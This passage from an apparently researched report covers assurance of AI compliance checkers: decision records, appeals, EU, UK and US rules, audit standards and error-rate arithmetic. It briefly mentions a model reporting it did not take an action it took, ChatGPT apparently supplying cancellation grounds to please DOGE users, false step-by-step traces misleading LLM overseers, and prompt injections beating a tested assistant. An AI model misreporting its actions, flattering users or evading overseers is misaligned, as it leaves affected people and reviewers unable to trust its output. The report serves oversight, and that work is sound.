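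The override rate is still useful as a warning. If it falls from 5% to 0.5% while planted errors go uncorrected, officers have probably stopped checking. Time spent on each file is a weaker signal. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones.

None of this covers files that never reach a reviewer, for which the bank still needs its random sample.

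### Challenges from the people affected

An applicant may see at once that the bank used last year's accounts, while a reviewer could miss it. But the applicant can point this out only if the refusal says which accounts the bank used. "Your application did not meet our lending policy" gives them nothing to correct. A useful notice states the decisive facts, the rule and the way to object. (Some people have legal rights to an explanation or to human intervention, depending on the country and the decision.)

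Someone who was not involved in the original decision should handle the objection and have the authority to change the result. Because doing research strengthened people's belief in answers they had already read, this reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the model's output or the first officer's decision.

Appeals are a biased source of information about errors. People complain about wrongful refusals, but an applicant the bank wrongly approved has no reason to object. Appeals may also be rare because the process is slow or nobody knows about it. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should look for other applicants affected by the same fault, which it can do only if it has kept good records.

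### What a decision record needs

A decision record should let someone who was not there work out what the system received, what it did and who accepted the result.

| What to record | In the loan example | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original files and the text that software extracted from them | Whether a page was missing or unreadable |
| Retrieved passages | The exact policy passages and annexes that the harness fetched | Whether the search failed or the model misread the text |
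| Rule version | The lending policy applied, with its dates | Whether the threshold was out of date |
| Model and harness version | The dated model name, prompt, settings and tools | Which other files the same fault affected |
| Output | The verdict and justification, word for word | What the officer actually saw |
| Actions | Every tool call, letter and change to the loan file | Whether the system did what it reported |
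| Reviewer and reasons | Who decided, what they saw, any earlier verdict and why they chose the final one | Whether anyone really reviewed the case |

The bank must store the output itself, because rerunning the case may produce a different answer and the supplier may have retired the model. It should also record actions separately from messages, since a model can generate a message denying an action it has just taken.

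The people allowed to read these records need different parts of them. An officer handling an appeal eventually needs the whole case. Applicants need only the facts, the rule and the reasons in their own case. Developers looking for a fault can usually work with records that omit names. Auditors and supervisors need complete records that they can read but not alter. The bank should log every access, because a full set of decision records contains nearly everything the bank knows about its customers.

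### Why the model's explanation is not a record

A model's explanation is only more generated text, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The record can therefore show the model's input and output, but usually not why the model produced that output. To find out whether a fact mattered, the bank can run the case several times with and without it.

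Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, show how easily such an account can be false. They wrote step-by-step accounts of how an assistant had supposedly chosen a restaurant. Some included a claim that the assistant had rechecked a requirement, such as the budget, that its choice violated. They then asked five language models to assess the recommendations and gave them customer reviews that always revealed the error.

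The models caught nearly every error despite the false claims. However, more detailed accounts made some of them reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Anthropic models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them. The study tested AI reviewers, not people, but the labelling is easy to copy. A loan record should show which borrower and loan each piece of evidence concerns.

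### Policy-as-Skill, a worked design

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, build much of this record into the system. They package each policy task as a "skill" with ten parts:

S = ⟨n, v, R, E, D, H, A, F, P, C⟩

n is the skill's name and v is its version. R limits the sources the skill may search, E lists the evidence it needs, and D defines the decisions it may return. H specifies when a person must review the case. A lists what to record, and F specifies what happens when evidence is missing. P is the prompt, and C holds context such as the user's role and where the data may go.

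If the bank lowers its collateral threshold, it issues version 2 of the skill. Old decisions still point to version 1, so an auditor can see which rules applied at the time. If an annex is missing, F makes the system return "unknown" or refer the case to a person. The fields to record include timestamps, version numbers, and the identifiers and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file. A bank would also want the reviewer's name and reasons.

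Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the design with a small model, Gemma 4, on 600 tasks based on invented or simplified policies:

| System | Right decisions | F1 for referring cases to a person | Completeness of audit fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with retrieval | 49.8% | 0.695 | 81% |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit checks | 53.8% | 0.854 | 100% |
| The same, plus fixed decision rules | 61.2% | 0.820 | 100% |

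The improvement in referrals is less impressive than it looks, because a program that referred every case would have scored 0.860, slightly more than Policy-as-Skill. A person needed to review 453 of the 600 cases. The test also does not show how the system treats a file with nothing wrong, because none of the reference decisions was a plain approval.

The fixed rules changed the model's decision on 401 tasks. They corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 right ones wrong. Their net gain came from tasks about conflicting policies, where the answer was always "needs review". They cut accuracy on risk classification from 70.7% to 47.3%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that such rules should apply only where a policy is explicit, such as when it prohibits something outright.

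The results are weak evidence that the design improves decisions, because a single expert curated the labels and the developers had studied the same 600 tasks while building the system. The list of parts is still worth copying. The audited version kept complete records but got 46% of its decisions wrong, so a full audit trail does not show that a decision was good.

### An assurance report with invented sources

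In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which can penalise jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. Deloitte compared the system with policy and business rules, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report*, dated 4 July 2025.

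DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* include a list of errors, raised by a welfare academic, that a journalist sent to DEWR in August. Deloitte's report cited two books that, according to their supposed author, did not exist, and a journal article that apparently did not exist either. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to complete citations and summarise a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had not told DEWR about this additional use, contrary to Deloitte's own policy.

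Human review was the main safeguard that failed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It corrected the references and the summary of the court case, but stood by its findings and recommendations. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte also refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

A reviewer could have caught the invented books by searching for them in a library catalogue, and software could do part of that work. DEWR did not know that AI had helped to produce the riskiest passages, so it was poorly placed to check them. The academic could challenge the report because it gave exact references that an outsider could look up.

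### Grants cancelled without reading the applications

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, were looking for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them.

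CBS News reports that, according to the ruling, DOGE staff acknowledged they had not examined any applications when they decided which grants to flag. They used ChatGPT to help produce reasons for cancelling the grants. Reader Supported News describes a larger role for ChatGPT, reporting that DOGE used it to decide which grants promoted DEI without ever telling it how DOGE defined the term. On either account, nobody could have checked ChatGPT's answers against a written rule.

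NEH staff who knew the grants had reviewed four years of awards and rated them "high, medium, or low" for promoting DEI, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a filing by the plaintiffs. But the court found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to cancel, as SDNY Blog reports. Those officials had not read the applications.

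ChatGPT's reasons were also poor evidence of why a grant was cancelled. In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, another plaintiff, the judge wrote that ChatGPT might have inferred that the staff wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Saving every prompt and answer would have exposed this pattern, but the answers still would not have been the real reasons for the decisions.

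Grant holders had little to challenge at first. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 1,400 recipients got "materially identical" notices, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains that details of DOGE's role emerged from testimony and records the plaintiffs obtained through the lawsuit. Few people can afford to sue to find out why they were refused, so the notice should contain the reasons.

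## What do laws and supervisors require?

Few laws deal specifically with AI in compliance work, and none of the main ones in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom sets a maximum error rate. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but they cover only some compliance uses and don't apply until December 2027. For now, organisations mainly have to follow data-protection law and their industry's existing rules, which apply whether a person or a model does the work.

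### Which compliance uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a vehicle, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Compliance systems are rarely part of a product, so whether they are high-risk usually depends on the list.

The list includes assessing the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people, not companies. According to the Act's recitals, such systems determine people's access to money, housing and electricity, and may repeat historical discrimination. The same loan checker could therefore be high-risk when it assesses a family's mortgage application but not a manufacturer's credit line.

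Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are exempt. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the law firm William Fry, concludes that anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily fall outside the list too, unless they also assess creditworthiness. The table applies the list to common compliance uses.

| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a consumer's loan application | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness | On the list |
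| Checking a company's loan application | Not high-risk, unless it also assesses an owner who guarantees the loan | The list covers only natural persons |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not high-risk if this is the main purpose | Exempt |
| Sorting money-laundering alerts | Ordinarily not high-risk | Not on the list |
| Screening job applicants against requirements | High-risk | On the list |
| Deciding who may receive or keep essential public benefits | High-risk | On the list |
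| Comparing new regulations with a firm's policies | Not high-risk | Not on the list |
| Judging whether another AI system complies with the Act | Not high-risk | Not on the list |

The high-risk list classifies systems by purpose, not by how much people rely on them. It can include a credit system that only advises an officer but omit a fraud system that freezes a customer's account by itself. An organisation that tests only its high-risk systems could therefore leave some of its most consequential ones untested.

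A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to the law firm Skadden's *European Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines define this exception narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as merely preparatory, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that only converts a consumer's documents into text might qualify for the exception, but a checker that returns "non-compliant" probably would not, even if an officer makes the final decision.

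The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The postponement to December 2027

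The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament endorsed the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

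The duties for high-risk AI systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit checkers, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The Commission had wanted the start to depend on how ready the supporting measures were. The final text sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, which makes planning easier.

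A bank that signs a three-year contract for a consumer credit checker today will still be using it when the duties begin, so the bank should ask the vendor now for the records and test results it will need.

### What the Act will require

If the bank builds this checker on a rented model, it is both provider and deployer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine a similar arrangement with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They explain that the company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, even though another company supplies the model. They also find that the builder may struggle to get the technical information it needs as evidence. The bank should settle what the supplier must disclose before signing the contract, while it has the most bargaining power.

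**Testing and accuracy.** The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance (Article 9), such as missing fewer than 5% of breaches. Performance must be consistent, but the Act does not specify how many times to repeat a test or how much results may differ between runs. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (Articles 13 and 15). A correct accuracy figure can still mislead if violations were much more common in the test set than in ordinary files.

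For most systems on the list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself (Article 43), so no outside body has to approve the provider's threshold.

**Logs.** The system must record events automatically (Article 12), and the bank must generally keep these logs for at least six months. If a borrower complains in the second year of a five-year loan, the bank may already have deleted the logs, so it should keep its decision records for as long as someone could dispute the loan.

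**Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the output (Article 14). The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). These conditions are sensible, but a bank could satisfy them on paper without measuring how many wrong verdicts its reviewers catch, so Green's objection still applies.

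**Monitoring.** Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must follow the system's instructions, monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The Act sets no sample size or alarm limit for monitoring. Banks can generally meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law.

**Impact assessment and explanation.** Public bodies, and firms that assess consumers' credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system (Article 27). The assessment covers who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. A person seriously affected by a resulting decision, such as a rejected borrower, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). Anyone who believes an organisation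 has broken the Act can complain to the authorities (Article 85).

### Decisions that no person makes

Data-protection law limits some systems that the AI Act leaves alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

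This rule can still apply when an officer signs the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German agency was itself making an automated decision when it computed a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly". A bank could be in a similar position if its officers refuse nearly every consumer that the checker marks "non-compliant", even if its procedures require human review.

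The UK has loosened its version of the rule. According to GLACIS (2026), a software vendor's guide, organisations have had a new legal basis since 5 February 2026 that lets them make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", which may include cases where an officer has no time to read the file.

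In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, says that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. It also warns about agents with very broad purposes and access to more personal data than they need. The report is not formal guidance, but organisations can address both concerns with least privilege and narrow tools, as in the investigators' assistant.

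These protections cover people but not companies, which leaves a large gap for compliance work. A firm that loses a licence or a loan because of a model's mistake has to rely on other law, such as administrative or contract law.

### Rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set rules for the government's own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies that use such systems must:

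- test them before use and complete an impact assessment
- monitor their performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate them and provide human oversight
- offer affected people a way to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private companies, and it lets each agency set its own measures and limits.

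The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies some room to avoid the rules. An agency that has a model draft its reasons, as happened with the NEH grants, could argue that its officials' judgement was the principal basis for the decision. That argument would be weaker if the model had also decided which grants to put forward, as Reader Supported News reported.

### The gap in US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced the supervisory guidance on "model risk management", which covers how banks should test, validate and control the quantitative models they rely on. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaces SR 11-7, the main guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

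The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

A bank might use three programs to look for money laundering. A statistical model scores each transaction, a fixed rule flags large cash deposits, and a language model reads the resulting alerts and recommends which ones to close. Only the statistical model falls within the guidance. The fixed rule is easy to test anyway, but the language model may be the least predictable of the three, and its mistakes could leave real crimes undetected.

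The exclusion can be read as allowing banks to experiment with these systems without building a full validation programme for each one. On this reading, the agencies decided that they did not yet know enough to write guidance on them. The guidance is also not enforceable, so excluding language models removes no binding duty.

On a more cautious reading, the exclusion limits only what the guidance covers. Anti-money-laundering law, fair-lending law and the general duty to run a bank safely still apply. A bank that fails to report suspicious transactions cannot excuse itself by saying that a language model closed the alerts. The agencies' wording gives this reading some support. The OCC states that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) states in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management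 Guidance* (2026) that non-compliance "alone" will not. The FDIC's wording leaves it room to criticise a bank whose poor controls cause some other problem.

The cautious reading is legally more convincing, but the permissive one is right that a bank can't look up what its examiners would consider adequate testing for a language model. The sensible response is to apply the older principles anyway, such as independent validation and continuing monitoring, and to record why the tests suit the use. This matters for smaller banks too, although the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to those with over $30 billion in assets.

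In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments but would not itself set a standard.

### Existing rules and new examples in the UK

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the FCA does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI under existing ones. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for their parts of the business, even when the firm buys a system from an outside supplier. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA also treats data quality as a core conduct risk and expects firms to understand drift and monitor their models continuously.

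Firms have found it hard to work out how these general rules apply to AI. Early in 2026, a House of Commons committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), published on 19 October, collects good and poor practices drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry and its testing programmes. One of those programmes, AI Live Testing, lets firms try systems in real conditions with the FCA's support (FOW, 2026).

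The FCA's examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on these providers. This risk applies to compliance systems, since a bank that depends on one supplier's model may be unable to replace it quickly if the supplier changes or withdraws it.

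Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their own uses with them and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Investment Week, 2026) objects that the examples reveal little about what those expectations are. Examples can show a firm what good governance looks like, but they are a poor substitute for a standard when it has to decide whether missing 3% of violations is acceptable.

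In November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. The FCA is only one of the bodies a bank has to follow. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five that produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

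Public bodies have more specific advice on testing, and the recommended tests are good and inexpensive. According to Yorke, the government's *AI Testing and Assurance Framework for Public Sector* (2025) recommends checking whether similar prompts get inconsistent answers, whether the system hands cases to people when it should, and whether non-technical users can spot made-up content. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times.

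The framework also gives an example pass mark, under which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This might suit a tool that drafts summaries, but it would be useless for a compliance checker if reviewers only counted correct verdicts, because a program that approves every file would score above 80% when breaches are rare.

The table compares the main requirements as of December 2026.

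| Where | Binding now | Guidance, or duties still to come | Who chooses the acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | AI Act duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| UK | Data-protection safeguards and existing financial rules | FCA examples and the government's testing framework | The organisation using the system |
| US federal agencies | M-25-21 practices for high-impact AI | None specific to compliance checking | The agency |
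| US banks | Anti-money-laundering, fair-lending and other existing law | Model guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank |

### Who should choose the pass mark?

The last column of the table reflects a wider pattern. Yorke analysed 37 documents on AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions, including the AI Act. The UK and EU bodies both expect organisations to test systems before use, monitor them, retest them after changes and have people review high-stakes results. But they leave providers and public bodies to make most of the important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough.

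The UK documents emphasise that public bodies should check their own use of AI, while the EU documents put substantial testing duties on providers. This affects what a buyer learns about a system. The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, but a UK public body can leave the model specification blank in its transparency record for some off-the-shelf models. The UK documents also seldom specify what should happen when a system fails a check.

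Yorke analysed what the documents require and did not study what organisations do. An AI assistant helped code the documents, and Yorke checked every entry but reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. The sample excludes guidance from individual EU member states. The main finding is still credible, because anyone can check that the AI Act requires thresholds but does not specify them.

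There is a good case for this discretion, because the right limit depends on the task and on how much of the output people check, and the organisation usually knows both best. A single legal limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. It could also encourage suppliers to improve the official score while neglecting errors that the score does not count.

One argument against this discretion is that the organisation choosing the measure often benefits from a flattering result. It can get such a result without being dishonest. In Yorke's experiment, leaving out disputed questions was enough to raise the reported accuracy, and none of the passages Yorke cites specifically addresses this effect. Discretion also requires expertise, and a small council may have nobody who can tell whether 50 test cases are enough. The documents do not show that such bodies can get the staff or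 time they need. The people affected can also hardly challenge a limit they have never seen.

Much of this objection is about hidden choices, which a regulator could address without setting the limit itself. Yorke suggests that guidance for consequential uses could ask organisations to report how much answers vary between runs and configurations, which errors the configurations share, which cases the evaluation left out and how the system selects cases for human review. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports would improve decisions, but they would show outsiders how an organisation reached its accuracy figure and still let a bank and a benefits office set different limits.

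The AI Act requires providers to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, so they cannot lawfully lower a threshold after seeing a bad result. They can still set thresholds too low from the start, and for most systems listed in Annex III, no independent assessor has to approve them.

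## What evidence would make assurance adequate?

Assurance is adequate when the evidence supports a specific claim about a specific use, for example that a loan checker misses under 5% of the breaches in corporate loan files. The main international standards for managing AI do not establish such a claim. The law mostly leaves the error limit to the organisation, which therefore has to make its own case for relying on the system. It can use certificates, tests and audits, but each supports only part of that case.

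### What a certificate, a test and an audit each establish

A vendor that sells a compliance checker may show buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies, objectives and procedures for AI. According to ISO (2023), the international standards body, the standard deals with AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certified vendor could follow a sound testing procedure and still sell a checker that misses one breach in five. The certificate does make it more likely that somebody keeps records and investigates complaints.

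A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. According to ISO (2025), its contents include conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, how long an audit should take, and the suspension of certificates. The market is young, and BSI (2025) reports that the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for this work, BSI itself, only in November 2025.

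ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people and society. It covers foreseeable misuse, thresholds for sensitive uses, approval and later review, among other topics (ISO, 2025). An assessment of the loan checker might find that a wrongful refusal could bankrupt a small firm. That would help the bank decide how many errors it can accept, but someone would still have to count how many the checker makes.

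An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show that a provider has met its duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced a European standard for that system, the first to support the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for the provider's organisation.

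| Form of assurance | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certified management system | The organisation has procedures for managing AI risks | Whether this checker catches breaches |
| Impact assessment | The organisation has considered who could be harmed and how | How often the harm happens |
| Product test | The error rate on cases like the tested ones | Other cases, later versions and other harnesses |
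| Audit opinion | An outsider examined the evidence for a stated claim | Anything outside that claim |
| Assurance case | The reasons why the evidence justifies a particular use | Whether the reasoning is sound, until someone tries to break it |

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, auditors can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong.

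Limited and reasonable assurance describe how sure the auditor is of a claim, which can be strict or lax, so neither level corresponds to an error rate for a language model. Suppose, for illustration, that limited assurance meant 80% confidence and reasonable assurance meant 95%, although ISAE 3000 gives no such percentages. The table shows how many files in breach the checker would then have to catch without a miss.

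| Claim | 80% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under 5% of breaches | 32 files | 59 files |
| Misses under 1% of breaches | 161 files | 299 files |

Limited assurance of the strict claim would take 161 files, while reasonable assurance of the lax claim would take 59. A vendor who advertises "reasonable assurance" without stating the claim therefore tells the buyer very little.

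There is also no agreement on what counts as a "material" error for a compliance checker. In accounting, an error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and auditors have decades of practice in judging this. For a compliance checker, one auditor might accept a 3% miss rate that another would reject, and both could defend their opinion. Unlike the accounts for a past year, a model can also change the week after its audit.

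### An assurance case for the loan checker

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and lists the assumptions that connect them. Yorke proposes a similar but short assurance record for public services. It would state the intended use and why errors matter there, the exact version tested, which cases were tested and which were left out, and the results. It would also set out the rule for human review and the triggers for further action, name the person responsible, and list what nobody has tested.

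The results would cover accuracy, varying answers, shared errors and any change in the overall conclusion. In Yorke's own experiment, the same five topics were the most common in every configuration, but three of the eight put international affairs ahead of government operations. A minister who asked what MPs raised most often would have got a different answer from those three.

The example below applies these fields to the loan checker and adds an expiry date. It assumes the checker has just passed the test plan described earlier, and the results are invented.

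| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For corporate loans of up to £2 million, the checker misses under 5% of applications that contain a breach, and under 1% of all applications contain a breach that it marked "compliant" |
| Permitted use | Officers may skip the checks marked "compliant", apart from a random sample. An officer decides every loan. Nobody may use the checker for consumer or farm loans |
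| Tested system | One dated model version, with its prompt, policy text, retrieval settings and tools |
| Evidence | One miss in 93 applications with confirmed breaches. One application with a missed breach in 473 ordinary ones. No mismatch between verdicts and the action log in any of the 566. Nine of 300 practice files changed verdict between identical runs, and experts read all nine |
| Cases left out | 14 applications with unreadable scans, which officers will continue to check by hand |
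| Assumptions | Next year's applications will resemble the tested ones. The known breaches were as hard to spot as other breaches. The experts recognised nearly every breach. The supplier will not alter the dated version. Nothing bypasses the harness |
| Remaining doubts | Kinds of breach that nobody at the bank has ever noticed, and applicants who learn which wording passes |
| Responsible people | The head of credit risk set the limits, and an auditor who did not build the checker examined the evidence |
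| Expiry | Twelve months, or the day the supplier retires the model version if that comes sooner |
| Withdrawal | Any of the bank's triggers for stopping or restricting the checker, or evidence that an assumption is false |

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the test results. If each of the five independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Nearly one in four such cases would therefore rest on at least one false assumption, even though the checker had passed every test. More test files from the same source would not reduce this risk.

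The bank's experts should therefore examine the weakest assumption next, probably the one about known breaches. They could take 200 loans that officers approved two years ago and check them from scratch. If they found breaches of a kind missing from the 93 test files, the bank would need to add them and test again.

Limits on permitted use also need enforcement. If the lending system accepts farm loan applications, a busy branch will sooner or later submit one, and the evidence doesn't cover it. A few lines of code can send those applications straight to an officer.

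### How the evidence rises with the harm

The loan checker's 5% limit should come from the cost of its mistakes. If the bank handles N applications a year, p is the share in breach, m the share of breaches that the checker misses, s the share of those misses that nobody corrects in time, and c the average cost of one, then:

expected yearly loss = N × p × m × s × c

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, 2% of them in breach, and will accept an expected loss of £200,000 a year. The table gives the highest acceptable miss rate for three uses of the same checker. The last column gives the number of breaches the checker would have to catch without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is no higher than that.

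| Use | Misses nobody corrects | Cost of each | Highest acceptable miss rate | Breaches to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising: an officer reads every file | 50% | £20,000 | 10% | 29 |
| Selecting: the officer skips what the checker clears | 100% | £20,000 | 5% | 59 |
| Acting: software pays out the loan at once | 100% | £100,000 | 1% | 299 |

The cost is higher in the last row because the money leaves the bank before anyone can ask for missing collateral. The calculation accounts for reversibility by assigning a lower cost to errors the bank can still undo.

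The first row assumes that officers catch half of what the checker misses, and that assumption needs its own evidence. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected only 31% of the suggestions that broke a definition rule. If officers caught misses at that rate, the acceptable miss rate would fall from 10% to about 7%, and the bank would need about 40 test breaches instead of 29.

Changing the model's role is often easier than collecting more evidence. A bank that can't find 299 confirmed breaches can require an officer to approve each payment. A person should also read the file and decide the case when an error could cause harm that has no sensible monetary value, such as cutting off someone's only income, because no realistic test would show that such errors almost never happen. An organisation also has to set a separate limit for wrongful refusals, because the people harmed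 by them don't choose the limit.

### A yearly audit or a continuous score?

In a yearly audit, an outside firm can question the claim itself, for example by asking why the bank tested no loans from its newest branch. But the audit covers the system only as it was on the day of the visit, and the supplier may update the model a month later.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that software should produce assurance continuously, as it already does for computer security at many companies. TAIP starts from a claim by management, divides it into risks and attaches automatic tests to each one. It turns the test results into scores between 0 and 1, compares each risk's score with a threshold, and combines the scores into one figure for the whole system. Lupo and colleagues reviewed 13 existing frameworks for AI audit and found that none supported this whole process.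 They rated TAIP as ready, on a scale they had designed.

Their worked example shows both the appeal and the danger. A fictional firm with 2,000 staff claims that its office assistant protects data and resists manipulation. Data protection counts for 60% of the score and resistance to manipulation for 40%:

- Data protection scored 0.85, above its threshold of 0.80.
- Resistance to manipulation scored 0.77, below its threshold of 0.80, partly because three of ten attempts to inject instructions succeeded.
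- The whole system scored 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or about 0.818, above the board's threshold of 0.80.

The result was "Green with Exceptions", although one of management's two claims was false. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide a failure, and their method reports each failed part and requires a repair. But busy directors may see only the word "green". With a perfect score for data protection, the system would have passed overall even if eight of the ten attacks had succeeded. In the actual test, one more successful attack would have lowered the score to 0.798, and the system would have failed.

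A better rule would reject the whole claim if any essential part fails. Lupo and colleagues use a rule of this kind to rate frameworks, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. It would also suit the loan checker, since excellent access controls don't compensate for missed breaches.

Continuous scores are also biased towards what software can measure. A program can confirm every minute that the approved model version is running and that nobody has widened the agent's permissions, but only an expert can judge whether the checker was right about a covenant. The most important number on the bank's dashboard depends on those expert judgements, so it might change only once a month even if the rest of the dashboard updates all day.

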